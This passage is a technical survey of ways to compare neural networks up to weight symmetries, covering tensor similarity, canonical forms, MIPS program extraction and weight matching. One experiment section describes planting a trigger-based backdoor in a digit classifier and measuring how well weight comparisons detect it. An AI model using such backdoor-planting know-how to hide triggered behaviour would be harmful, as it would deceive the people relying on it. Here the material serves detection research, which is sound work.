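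Tran, Vo and colleagues built such a reader for transformers and trained it to predict from the weights how well a transformer generalises. They used more than 125,000 checkpoints of small transformers that either classified handwritten digits or sorted news articles by topic. They report that their reader consistently beat the other architectures they tried, which suggests that building in the symmetries helps. However, the reader predicts a single number about a whole network and does not locate a circuit. They also define the symmetries for a transformer block without skip connections, so their symmetry group contains no rotation of a residual stream. A reader built on that group could give different outputs for two rotated copies of an ordinary language model.

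A reader that locates circuits would need examples with the right heads labelled. *B09 — Weight Classifier*, a page in the online guide by Mechanistic Validity, proposes training a simple classifier on features such as the effective rank of a head's QK and OV products, with labels from experiments on activations. The page gives no results. Such a classifier would inherit any errors in those experiments.

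### Tensor similarity

None of the invariants above follows a computation through an MLP, because its nonlinear function stands between the weight matrices. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid the obstacle by changing the architecture. They use bilinear layers, which are SwiGLU layers without the SiLU function:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big[(\tilde{x}W_{\text{gate}})\odot(\tilde{x}W_{\text{up}})\big]W_{\text{down}},\qquad \tilde{x}=(1,x).$$

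The 1 in front of $x$ takes the place of biases. Every output is now a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. If neuron $h$ has the columns $g_h$ in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $u_h$ in $W_{\text{up}}$, then output $k$ is

$$y_k=\tilde{x}\,T_k\,\tilde{x}^{\top},\qquad T_k=\sum_h (W_{\text{down}})_{hk}\;g_hu_h^{\top} .$$

Together the matrices $T_k$ form a tensor, an array with three indices. Reordering the neurons only reorders the sum, and rescaling cancels within each term. But bilinear neurons have one more symmetry. A neuron's gate and up columns can trade places without changing the output, and this transposes the neuron's term in $T_k$. Symmetrisation removes the difference:

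$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(T_k+T_k^{\top}\big).$$

Replacing $T_k$ with $S_k$ leaves the output unchanged for every input. Since each quadratic polynomial has exactly one symmetric matrix, two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when all their $S_k$ agree. The $S_k$ are therefore a complete invariant of the function. Unlike the theorems on tanh and ReLU networks, this result has no exceptions.

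For example, one neuron can compute $x_1x_2$ directly. Two neurons can compute it as a difference of squares:

$$x_1x_2=\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

Leaving out the constant input, the matrices are

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T'=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=S'=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

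The cosine similarity of $T$ and $T'$ is 0.71, and after symmetrisation it is 1. Tensor similarity is this cosine, taken over all outputs at once:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_k\langle S_k^{A},S_k^{B}\rangle}{\lVert S^{A}\rVert\,\lVert S^{B}\rVert}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. A cosine equals 1 only if one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other, so the similarity is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. A layer and its negative have a similarity of $-1$, so the method distinguishes them even though their singular values are the same.

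In the example, tensor similarity does not distinguish multiplying two numbers from subtracting one square from another, although these are arguably different algorithms, just as $2x+2$ and $2(x+1)$ are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the method as verifying that two networks execute the same internal logic.

### The Gaussian metric and deeper networks

Values below 1 depend on how the entries of the tensor are weighted, which the paper calls the choice of metric. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose weights that give the similarity a meaning in terms of behaviour. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For layers without the constant input, the average product of two outputs is then

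$$\mathbb{E}\big[(xSx^{\top})(xS'x^{\top})\big]=2\,\mathrm{tr}(SS')+\mathrm{tr}(S)\,\mathrm{tr}(S').$$

The right-hand side contains only weights, so it gives the exact average over random inputs without running the network. The choice of metric can change the similarity. For example, the functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a plain similarity of 0, because their symmetric matrices have no nonzero entry in common. Under the Gaussian metric their similarity is $1/3$, because both outputs are never negative. The guarantee about a similarity of 1 holds for both metrics.

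Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and the full tensor soon becomes too large to store. The paper's algorithm avoids building it by computing the overlaps between the outputs of the two networks' first layers, using these to compute the overlaps for the second layers, and so on up to the last. For bilinear layers, each step takes only a few matrix multiplications. The algorithm also handles attention if the softmax is replaced by the entrywise product of two linear attention patterns.

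The guarantee is weaker for deep networks, however. Symmetrising the whole tensor would take too much computation, so the algorithm symmetrises each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still implies that the functions are proportional, but equal functions can now have a similarity below 1. For example, suppose one two-layer network computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$. Both compute the product of all four inputs, but $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ have no overlap with $x_1x_3$ or $x_2x_4$, so the algorithm finds a similarity of 0. This may be acceptable for a template search, since the two networks compute different intermediate results.

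### What the experiments found

The most striking test concerns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, all labelled as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. For several measures of similarity, they computed how much more alike two checkpoints are if they come from the same side of the change than if they come from opposite sides:

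| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Someone who does not know the trigger cannot use the last measure, and clean images reveal almost nothing. Tensor similarity does better than either clean images or raw weights, but its margin over raw weights is modest. In a post also called *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the researchers say that raw weights are not a bad baseline here. All the checkpoints come from one training run, in which neurons are unlikely to change places, so the experiment barely tests the benefit of invariance. The researchers also say that looking only at the output for 9 would be cheating for someone who doesn't know the target, though they expect that tracing the change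 through the weights would lead to that output.

A second experiment used the same kind of network to study forgetting. The researchers trained it on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. After the removal, tensor similarity grouped the network with its earlier versions that had not been trained on 9. The part of the tensor for the output 9 accounted for almost all of the change. Comparisons of outputs and of raw weights showed the pattern only faintly.

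One variant of this experiment comes close to a template search. The researchers trained another network from a different random seed and calculated how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9, subtracting the earlier tensor from the later one. They compared this difference with the checkpoints of the original network. The similarity rose when that network learned 9, fell when it forgot, and recovered when it learned 9 again. The difference served as a template for "recognises 9", even though the neurons of the two networks had no common order. The networks shared inputs and outputs, so their tensors had common coordinates for both.

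In the third experiment, a bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task first memorise the examples and only later learn a general solution based on a few frequencies, a change known as grokking. Tensor similarity separated the initial, memorising and final stages. It also showed that the network kept reorganising after reaching perfect accuracy on new examples. The frequencies in its weights settled only near the end of training.

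The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about four billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers did not investigate what changed at those transitions, so it is hard to know whether the method detects important changes or differences that do not affect the model's behavior on real text.

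### Which architectures and which inputs

Almost no current language model consists of bilinear layers. The method does not apply to models with SwiGLU, GELU or softmax attention, because their output is not a polynomial of fixed degree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, but argue that bilinear models perform comparably to standard ones in several studies and are useful test beds in any case. This is little help to someone who has to search an existing host, because replacing its activation functions and retraining it would produce a different network.

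A reader of the post on *When Are Two Networks the Same?* objected that nearly all possible inputs to a language model are random strings, so a measure that weighs every input would mostly reflect how two models differ on nonsense. This objection would apply even if every model were bilinear. One of the researchers replied that showing such differences is a feature of the method, and that anyone who disagrees can replace the Gaussian metric with one based on the covariance of a chosen dataset.

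For backdoors the reply is convincing, because a trigger may well look like nonsense. It is weaker for a template search, where large differences on irrelevant inputs could hide a circuit that two models share. In a small example of this from the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of these, tensor similarity correlated at more than 0.9 with the similarity of the outputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always $-10$, the correlation fell to 0.61, because many of the weights no longer affected the answer. A metric fitted to the data could correct for this, but the comparison would then depend on the choice of inputs, which reading weights was meant to avoid.

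## Reducing equivalent weights to one canonical form

A canonical form rewrites a network's weights by a fixed rule so that equivalent networks become identical, much as 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2. The result is still a set of weights, whereas an invariant replaces the weights with quantities that no symmetry can change. A searcher could therefore rewrite the template and the host by the same rule and compare them entry by entry.

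Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, set two conditions for such a rule $c$:

$$c(\theta)\in\mathcal{O}(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c(g\cdot\theta)=c(\theta)\quad\text{for every symmetry }g .$$

The first condition keeps the result in the orbit, so it is still a network that computes the original function. The second ensures that every member of the orbit gives the same result. An invariant has to meet only the second condition. A rule that meets both is a complete invariant, because if $c(\theta)=c(\theta')$, the orbits of $\theta$ and $\theta'$ share a point and are therefore the same.

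### ReLU layers

For a ReLU layer, the rule has to fix each neuron's scale and the order of the neurons. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) fixes the scale by dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, then multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. It works upwards from the first layer because rescaling one layer's outgoing weights changes the next layer's incoming weights. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) fixes the order by sorting the neurons by their first incoming weight.

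The table shows both steps applied to the XOR template and its reordered, rescaled host. Each bracket holds a neuron's two incoming weights and its bias, followed by its outgoing weight. The length includes the bias, and the neurons are sorted by their first weight, from largest to smallest.

| Step | Template | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | $(1,1,0)\to1$ and $(1,1,-1)\to-2$ | $(0.5,0.5,-0.5)\to-4$ and $(4,4,0)\to0.25$ |
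| Lengths | 1.414 and 1.732 | 0.866 and 5.657 |
| After rescaling | $(0.707,0.707,0)\to1.414$ and $(0.577,0.577,-0.577)\to-3.464$ | $(0.577,0.577,-0.577)\to-3.464$ and $(0.707,0.707,0)\to1.414$ |
| After sorting | unchanged | same as the template |

Both versions end with outgoing weights of 1.414 and −3.464, in that order. Leaving the bias out of the length would also fix the scale, but both neurons would then have a first weight of 0.707, so the sort could not order them.

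The rule needs small changes for other activation functions. A tanh neuron cannot be rescaled without changing the network's function, so the rule fixes its sign instead, for example by making its first incoming weight positive. GELU neurons only need sorting. In a SwiGLU layer, the rule can give each "up" column unit length and a positive first entry, then sort the neurons by their gate columns, which cannot be rescaled or flipped in sign.

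Some papers use the term for a looser procedure. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) rescales ReLU neurons as above but orders them by aligning each network to a reference network, and *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) aligns vision transformers in a similar way. *Geometric Flow Models* notes that such alignments are approximate, so the procedure removes the scaling symmetry exactly but the permutation symmetry only approximately.

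### Attention heads

For an attention head, the singular value decomposition of the QK and OV products supplies a rule. Write $W_{QK}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ holds the head's $d_h$ singular values in decreasing order. The new weights are

$$W_Q\to U\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad W_K\to V\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

Their product is still $W_{QK}$. For the OV product, with its own $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, the rule in TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, a page in the manual of a software library for interpretability, is

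$$W_V\to U\Sigma,\qquad W_O\to V^{\top}.$$

The singular values can be placed by any convention, as long as both networks follow the same one. Splitting them evenly between queries and keys minimises the sum of their squared weights. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of transformers, uses this fact to penalise complicated heads with little computation. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) suggests that weight decay therefore pushes training toward one particular representative of each set of equivalent weights. But weight decay does not determine a head's rotation, so a trained head may be close to an even split and still need the decomposition.

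The singular value decomposition does not fix the sign of each pair of singular vectors, since negating a column of $U$ and the matching column of $V$ leaves the product unchanged. A head of width 64 would have $2^{64}$ equally good forms for its queries and keys, so the rule must also fix the signs, for example by making the entry with the largest absolute value in each column of $U$ positive.

TransformerLens moves the value bias into the output bias. It adds the query and key biases to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as an extra row and decomposes the enlarged product. This preserves the function but breaks the second condition. The key bias changes the enlarged product without affecting attention, so two heads that differ only in their key bias get different forms. Setting the key bias to zero first fixes this.

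In a model with rotary embeddings, the query–key recipe also breaks the first condition. The decomposition mixes coordinates from planes that rotate at different frequencies, which changes the attention scores between tokens at different positions. A valid rule must treat each plane separately. It can scale the plane's query and key columns to equal length, then rotate the plane until the first row of its query columns points along the first axis.

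With grouped queries and no rotary embeddings, the searcher can stack a group's query matrices vertically, multiply the stack by the shared $W_K^{\top}$, and decompose the product. For the shared values, the searcher can place the group's output matrices side by side and decompose the product of the shared value matrix with them.

### The residual stream

Folding the gains of the normalisation layers into the weights leaves one rotation $R$ to fix for the whole model. The embedding alone can fix it. Decompose $E=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and choose $R=V$. The new embedding is

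$$ER=U\Sigma ,$$

with columns that are perpendicular to one another and sorted by length. The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $E^{\top}E$, so this puts the stream into an eigenbasis of the embedding. If another network is a rotated copy with embedding $ES$, its eigenvectors are $S^{\top}V$, and its new embedding is $ES\,S^{\top}V=EV$, the same as before. Every other matrix that touches the stream turns along with it. The signs of the axes again need a rule of their own.

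The alternative is an eigenbasis of the covariance of the stream's activations, which Ashkboos and colleagues use as the rotation for compression. It favours directions that the model uses heavily on real text, whereas the embedding's eigenbasis reflects only what enters the first layer. But computing it requires running the model, and the axes then depend on the text used.

The steps have to follow a fixed order, because sorting neurons by their first incoming weight or choosing signs by the largest entry makes sense only once the stream has fixed axes. Gong and colleagues remark that the rotation shared across layers has been studied less than the symmetries inside heads. Apparently no one has published an attempt to recognise circuits with a full canonical form of a transformer.

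### Turning recurrent networks into programs

The fullest use of normal forms to recover algorithms concerns smaller networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. Such a network reads a list one item at a time and updates a hidden state $h$. In the simplest case, with column vectors,

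$$h_i=Wh_{i-1}+Vx_i+b,\qquad y_i=G(Uh_i+c).$$

There is no normalisation layer, so any invertible matrix $A$ gives an equivalent network with weights $AWA^{-1}$, $AV$, $Ab$ and $UA^{-1}$. Michaud and colleagues apply five steps, always in the same order:

1. Whitening runs the network on its training data and rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. This only makes the next step numerically stable.
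2. The Jordan normal form makes $W$ as nearly diagonal as possible, so that the hidden variables affect one another as little as possible. Some matrices, such as one that shifts a list along by one place, have no diagonal form and keep some ones just above the diagonal. Pairs of complex eigenvalues become $2\times2$ blocks of real numbers.
3. A Toeplitz transformation uses the freedom that the Jordan form leaves. Upper-triangular matrices with constant diagonals commute with a Jordan block, so they can simplify the input weights $V$ without disturbing $W$.
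4. De-biasing removes any part of $b$ that $W$ maps to zero and adjusts the output bias to compensate.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

The last step, rounding, can change the function slightly, so the rounded weights may fall outside the original orbit. Rounding assumes that the trained weights are just an imprecise version of integer weights. If they are, it would be acceptable in a template search.

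One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the five steps, its program has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as $a\leftarrow-b+c+190$. With them, each variable takes its neighbour's previous value, the newest number enters at one end, and the output is $a+b+c+d+e$. According to *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), a thesis that includes this work, the Jordan form simplified the updates, and the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps reduced the number of places where the input appears and the number of terms in the output. Quantisation turned all the variables into integers.

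MIPS extracts the program from the hidden states that the network takes on as it runs. It first looks for discrete values among them. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In several dimensions, it looks for a distorted grid. If the states form $2^b$ clusters instead, it tries every way of labelling them with $b$ bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. MIPS then turns the network into lookup tables and searches for short formulas to replace them. For binary addition, it found four clusters, which stood for an output bit and a carry bit, and produced the usual method of adding column by column with a carry.

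Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. Of these 32, 18 are delays, sums, differences or simple simulations of motion, in which the output depends linearly on the inputs apart from constants. The normal form suits such tasks best. When the update contains ReLU neurons, MIPS calculates $W$ as if they were absent, so the Jordan form simplifies a linear update that the network doesn't compute.

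The failures had two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the grid of hidden states, so the lookup table had a few wrong integers and no short formula fitted it. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a finite set of states.

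Michaud and colleagues say that the five steps sometimes decided whether MIPS succeeded, but the total of 32 is a result for the whole pipeline. For 16 of the tasks, the hidden state needed only one number, so $A$ was only a scale factor. The networks were also unusually easy to simplify, because an automatic search had chosen the smallest architecture that could learn each task, and each network did only that task. MIPS is good evidence that a normal form can expose an algorithm when the whole network implements it. It is not structural evidence, because whitening and program extraction both require running the network.

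### How near-ties change the result

The Jordan form is also a good example of how fragile canonical forms can be. Michaud and colleagues consider the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ \delta&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\delta=0$, this matrix is already in Jordan form. For any positive $\delta$, the Jordan form is diagonal, with entries $\sqrt{\delta}$ and $-\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.0001 in one weight therefore replaces the 1 in the corner with a zero and puts 0.01 and −0.01 on the diagonal. A trained network never has a $\delta$ of exactly zero, so MIPS treats values below a tolerance of 0.7 as zero. The form still changes abruptly, but at a different value. The tolerance can also group eigenvalues inconsistently. With eigenvalues of 0, 0.5 and 1, it would group 0 with 0.5 and 0.5 with 1, but not 0 with 1.

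Sorting has the same weakness. Suppose two neurons have weights $(0.500,\,3)$ and $(0.501,\,-2)$, and the rule puts the smaller first weight first. If another network has 0.502 in place of 0.500, the neurons change places. The raw weights differ by 0.002, but the canonical forms differ by about 7.1. Such close pairs are common. In a layer of 512 neurons with normally distributed first weights, about 740 pairs lie within 1% of a standard deviation of each other. In a deep network, swapping the first two neurons of a layer also gives every neuron in the next layer a new first weight, which may change that layer's whole order.

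Singular vectors and eigenvectors can cause trouble by rotating into each other, even if they don't swap. For example, a symmetric matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its eigenvectors. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 turns both eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would turn them by about half a degree. The rotation depends on the size of the noise relative to the gap between neighbouring values, and a stream of width 4,096 has 4,095 such gaps. Even differences in rounding between hardware can be enough. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, numerical instability can make the singular vectors of one model inconsistent across devices.

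When near-tied vectors rotate into each other, the subspace they span barely moves. A searcher can therefore compare subspaces instead of individual vectors, but then has no fixed axes within each subspace.

### Why no rule avoids the jumps

Dym and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, no rule for choosing a canonical form under reordering or rotation ensures that a small change in the weights always causes a small change in the result. Their theorems are about sets of points in space, but they apply to a layer because it is such a set, with one point per neuron and one coordinate per weight.

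A canonical form that puts two neurons with two weights each in a fixed order must jump somewhere as the weights vary. The neurons can be represented as two points in a plane, which can move continuously around each other through half a turn until each has taken the other's place. The layer is then the same as at the start except for the order of its neurons, so its canonical form must be the same too. But if the form never jumped, the neuron listed first would stay first throughout and end where the other began, so the list would have changed, which is a contradiction. Neurons with only one weight each are points on a line and cannot trade places without meeting, so sorting is continuous for them.

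Dym and colleagues show that no continuous rule exists for rotations and reflections of $d$-dimensional space when there are more than $d$ points. In a language model, the points are the rows of the embedding, and the vocabulary is normally much larger than the width of the stream. For rotations of a plane, two points are enough to make a continuous rule impossible, so the rule for turning each rotary plane must also be discontinuous. It jumps where the first row of the query columns is zero and therefore has no direction.

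The theorems establish that jumps exist, but not that trained networks lie near them. Although the jumps hardly matter for exact copies of a network, they do affect comparisons between networks that are only similar, as a template and its host always are.

Dym and colleagues propose using several weighted forms instead of one. A layer's neurons are sorted along many different directions, and each ordering gets a weight that falls to zero as any two neurons approach a tie, so an ordering has zero weight when it changes. For $n$ distinct neurons with $d$ parameters each, $n(d-1)$ directions are enough. With 512 neurons, each with 512 incoming weights and a bias, that is 262,144 orderings, which is far fewer than $512!$ but still many.

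In a test on handwritten digits converted into unordered sets of 100 points, a classifier was 25.5% accurate when it ignored order and 85.6% accurate when it used a single sort. With 25 randomly drawn weighted orderings, accuracy rose to 88.4–88.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the single sort, despite its discontinuities. However, the classifier could learn from many examples to tolerate some disorder, whereas a comparison with one template involves no such training.

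*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) gives another reason to allow several forms: sometimes no single one exists. Flipping the sign of the eigenvector $(1,-1)$ gives the same vector as swapping its entries, so if the order of the entries is arbitrary, no rule can single out one sign. A searcher can then keep both candidates and accept a match with either. But 20 independent choices of this kind give about a million candidates, and each additional candidate makes a chance match more likely.

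### A template does not have the same form inside a host

Even without any noise, a template's canonical form can change when it becomes part of a larger network. Suppose that a host contains the XOR template with its neurons in the original order and at the original scale. The only difference is that the first neuron also reads a third input, with a weight of 3:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+3x_3)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

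Whenever $x_3=0$, this network computes exactly what the template does. If the searcher looks only at the weights that the template covers, the raw numbers are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. Now put the whole host into canonical form. The first neuron's length is $\sqrt{1+1+9}\approx3.317$ instead of 1.414, so its weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$ shrink to 0.302. The second neuron keeps its 0.577 and moves to the top of the list:

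| Position | Template alone | The same weights inside the host |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | $(0.707,0.707,0)\to1.414$ | $(0.577,0.577,-0.577)\to-3.464$ |
| Second neuron | $(0.577,0.577,-0.577)\to-3.464$ | $(0.302,0.302,0)\to3.317$ |

The cosine similarity is now −0.77. Canonicalising the two networks separately has hidden a perfect match that was plain in the raw weights.

Attention heads have the same problem. Suppose a template head's QK product has strength 1 along a direction $u$ for both queries and keys. A host head contains this component plus a second one of strength 1, also for both queries and keys, along a direction 37 degrees from $u$. The singular value decomposition of their sum gives a direction halfway between the two, with a singular value of 1.8, and a direction perpendicular to it, with a singular value of 0.2. The template's direction $u$ is not among the singular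 vectors, although the host head still contains the template's component.

This qualifies the results of *Beyond Components*, which splits heads and MLPs into singular directions and reports separate computations within a single component. These directions can help analyse a head, but they match a template's directions only if the head's other functions are perpendicular to the template. The problem is wider in the residual stream, because the embedding's eigenbasis depends on every token's vector. If two models embed a few thousand rare words differently, their axes can differ everywhere, including in circuits that never handle those words.

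Canonicalising only part of the host works if the searcher knows which part to select. In the XOR example, cutting out the two neurons, with their weights from $x_1$ and $x_2$, their biases and their outgoing weights, and then canonicalising them gives exactly the template's canonical form. A searcher who doesn't know which part to select still has to try different selections, though canonicalising each one removes the need to try different orders and scales for it. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs of each, so there are about 17 billion ways to choose two inputs and two neurons, even with a single output.

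This list is finite for neurons. But in a residual stream with arbitrary axes, the relevant subspace can point in any direction, so the searcher has to find it by optimisation.

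## Aligning two networks by weight matching

A canonical form rewrites each network separately, so a small difference between two networks can put their neurons in different orders. Weight matching compares the two networks directly. It searches one network's orbit for the weights that lie closest to the other network's:

$$d(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\min_{g\in G}\ \lVert\theta_A-g\cdot\theta_B\rVert .$$

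When $G$ contains only reorderings, this distance varies continuously with the weights, because it is the smallest of finitely many distances, one for each ordering, and each of those varies continuously. In the earlier example with neurons $(0.500,3)$ and $(0.501,-2)$, changing 0.500 to 0.502 moved the sorted forms 7.1 apart, but under the best pairing of neurons the original and changed weights are only 0.002 apart.

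### Pairing neurons by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues developed the best-known version in 2022, in order to average independently trained networks. It considers reorderings only. A reordering $\pi$ does not change the length of a list of weights, so

$$\lVert\theta_A-\pi\cdot\theta_B\rVert^2=\lVert\theta_A\rVert^2+\lVert\theta_B\rVert^2-2\,\langle\theta_A,\ \pi\cdot\theta_B\rangle ,$$

and the smallest distance goes with the largest dot product. In a network with one hidden layer, this dot product is a sum with one term for each pair of matched neurons. The term, or score, for a pair is the dot product of their incoming weights and biases plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.

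Finding the best reordering is then a linear assignment problem, in which the neurons in two lists are paired one to one so that the total score is highest. A layer of 512 neurons requires computing 262,144 scores. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best pairing in polynomial time, without trying all $512!$ orderings.

For the XOR template and its reordered, rescaled host, the scores are:

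| | Host neuron 1 | Host neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Template neuron 1 | −3 | 8.25 |
| Template neuron 2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The 9.5, for example, is $0.5+0.5+0.5$ from the incoming weights and bias plus $(-2)\times(-4)=8$ from the outgoing weights. Keeping the host's order gives a total of $-3+7.5=4.5$, and swapping its neurons gives $8.25+9.5=17.75$. Weight matching therefore picks the swap but does not undo the rescaling, so the cosine similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.80 rather than to 1.

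In other networks, rescaling can lead the assignment to a wrong answer. Take $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and a copy with the neurons in the same order. In the copy, the second neuron's incoming weights are ten times as large and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. The correct pairing scores $10+20.1=30.1$, but the wrong one scores $30.1+4=34.1$, so weight matching would swap two neurons that were already in the right places. With ReLU networks, a searcher should therefore fix each neuron's scale first, as the canonical form does. For an exact copy, the correct pairing then always gets the highest total, because no vector of the same norm has a larger dot product with a weight vector than that vector itself.

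### Networks with several hidden layers

In a deeper network, the incoming weights of one layer are the outgoing weights of the layer before, so the orderings depend on one another. Number the weight matrices from 1 to $L$ and let $P_\ell$ reorder hidden layer $\ell$ of network B. Inputs and outputs keep their order, so $P_0=P_L=I$. The task is to maximise

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle W_\ell^{A},\ P_{\ell-1}^{\top}W_\ell^{B}P_\ell\big\rangle .$$

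Each $P_\ell$ appears in only two terms of this sum. If all the other orderings are fixed, these two terms combine into

$$\langle P_\ell,S_\ell\rangle,\qquad S_\ell=(W_\ell^{B})^{\top}P_{\ell-1}W_\ell^{A}+W_{\ell+1}^{B}P_{\ell+1}(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}.$$

Entry $(j,i)$ of $S_\ell$ is the score for pairing neuron $j$ of B with neuron $i$ of A, given the current order of the neighbouring layers. This is a linear assignment problem again, and it leads to a simple loop:

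1. Start with every layer of B in its original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in a random order. For each one, compute $S_\ell$ and solve the assignment problem.
3. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing.

The loop always ends, because every change raises the total score and there are finitely many orderings. But it can stop at an ordering that only a simultaneous change to two layers would improve. The ordering it reaches depends on the random order in which it visits the layers. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) found that the accuracy of the averaged network varied by up to 10% when only the random seed of the matching procedure changed.

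Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. They start from the quadratic assignment problem, a standard hard problem in which one permutation must reorder both the rows and the columns of a table $C$ to fit another table $D$. Weight matching allows different permutations for rows and columns, but adding a large number to the diagonal of $C$ and subtracting it from the diagonal of $D$ makes every solution with two different permutations worse than every solution that uses the same one for both. A fast method for weight matching would therefore also solve quadratic assignment.

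This result concerns the worst case. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth and colleagues scrambled a network at random and matched it to the original, and the loop recovered the exact permutation within three or four passes. Matching two MLPs with three hidden layers of 512 neurons took three seconds. An exact reordered copy of a whole network is therefore easy to recognise in practice. Matching networks that are only similar is harder, and repeating the passes helps a great deal. For two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the averaged network was about 7% accurate after a single pass and 51% accurate after the full loop.

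### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

Researchers usually judge an alignment by whether the two networks can be averaged. They move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure how far the loss rises above the endpoints' average:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

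This is the loss barrier. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons can remove the barrier between most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their evidence was indirect. They found that the barriers between separately trained networks resembled those between a network and a randomly reordered copy of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the result would be the same if barriers separated all trained networks, however their neurons were ordered.

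Actually finding the reorderings gives stronger evidence. On MNIST (handwritten digits), weight matching removed the barrier between two MLPs, and their average had a lower test loss than either. On CIFAR-10, it removed the barrier between ResNet20 classifiers only when they were much wider than normal. On ImageNet, it lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67%, but the averaged network's accuracy was 51%, well below that of a single ResNet50.

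Ainsworth and colleagues list other failures, including networks early in training, MLPs trained with unsuitable learning rates, and ConvNeXt, an image classifier with few permutation symmetries. The narrow networks are the most instructive case because their training curves resemble each other as closely as those of wide networks do. Either the loop misses a good reordering, or something other than a reordering relates the networks. They suspect the second explanation, but a failed search cannot refute the conjecture because so many orderings remain untried.

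### Two networks that no reordering connects

The conjecture is restricted to networks that come from ordinary training, and Ainsworth and colleagues built a pair of networks by hand to show why. The inputs are points in a square, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and the task is to detect points with $x_1<0$ and $x_2>0$. Both networks have two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and on the whole square both compute

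$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2),$$

which is zero for points of the required kind and negative for almost all others. They do so in a different order:

| Layer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1-x_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $1+x_2$ |
| Second | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ |

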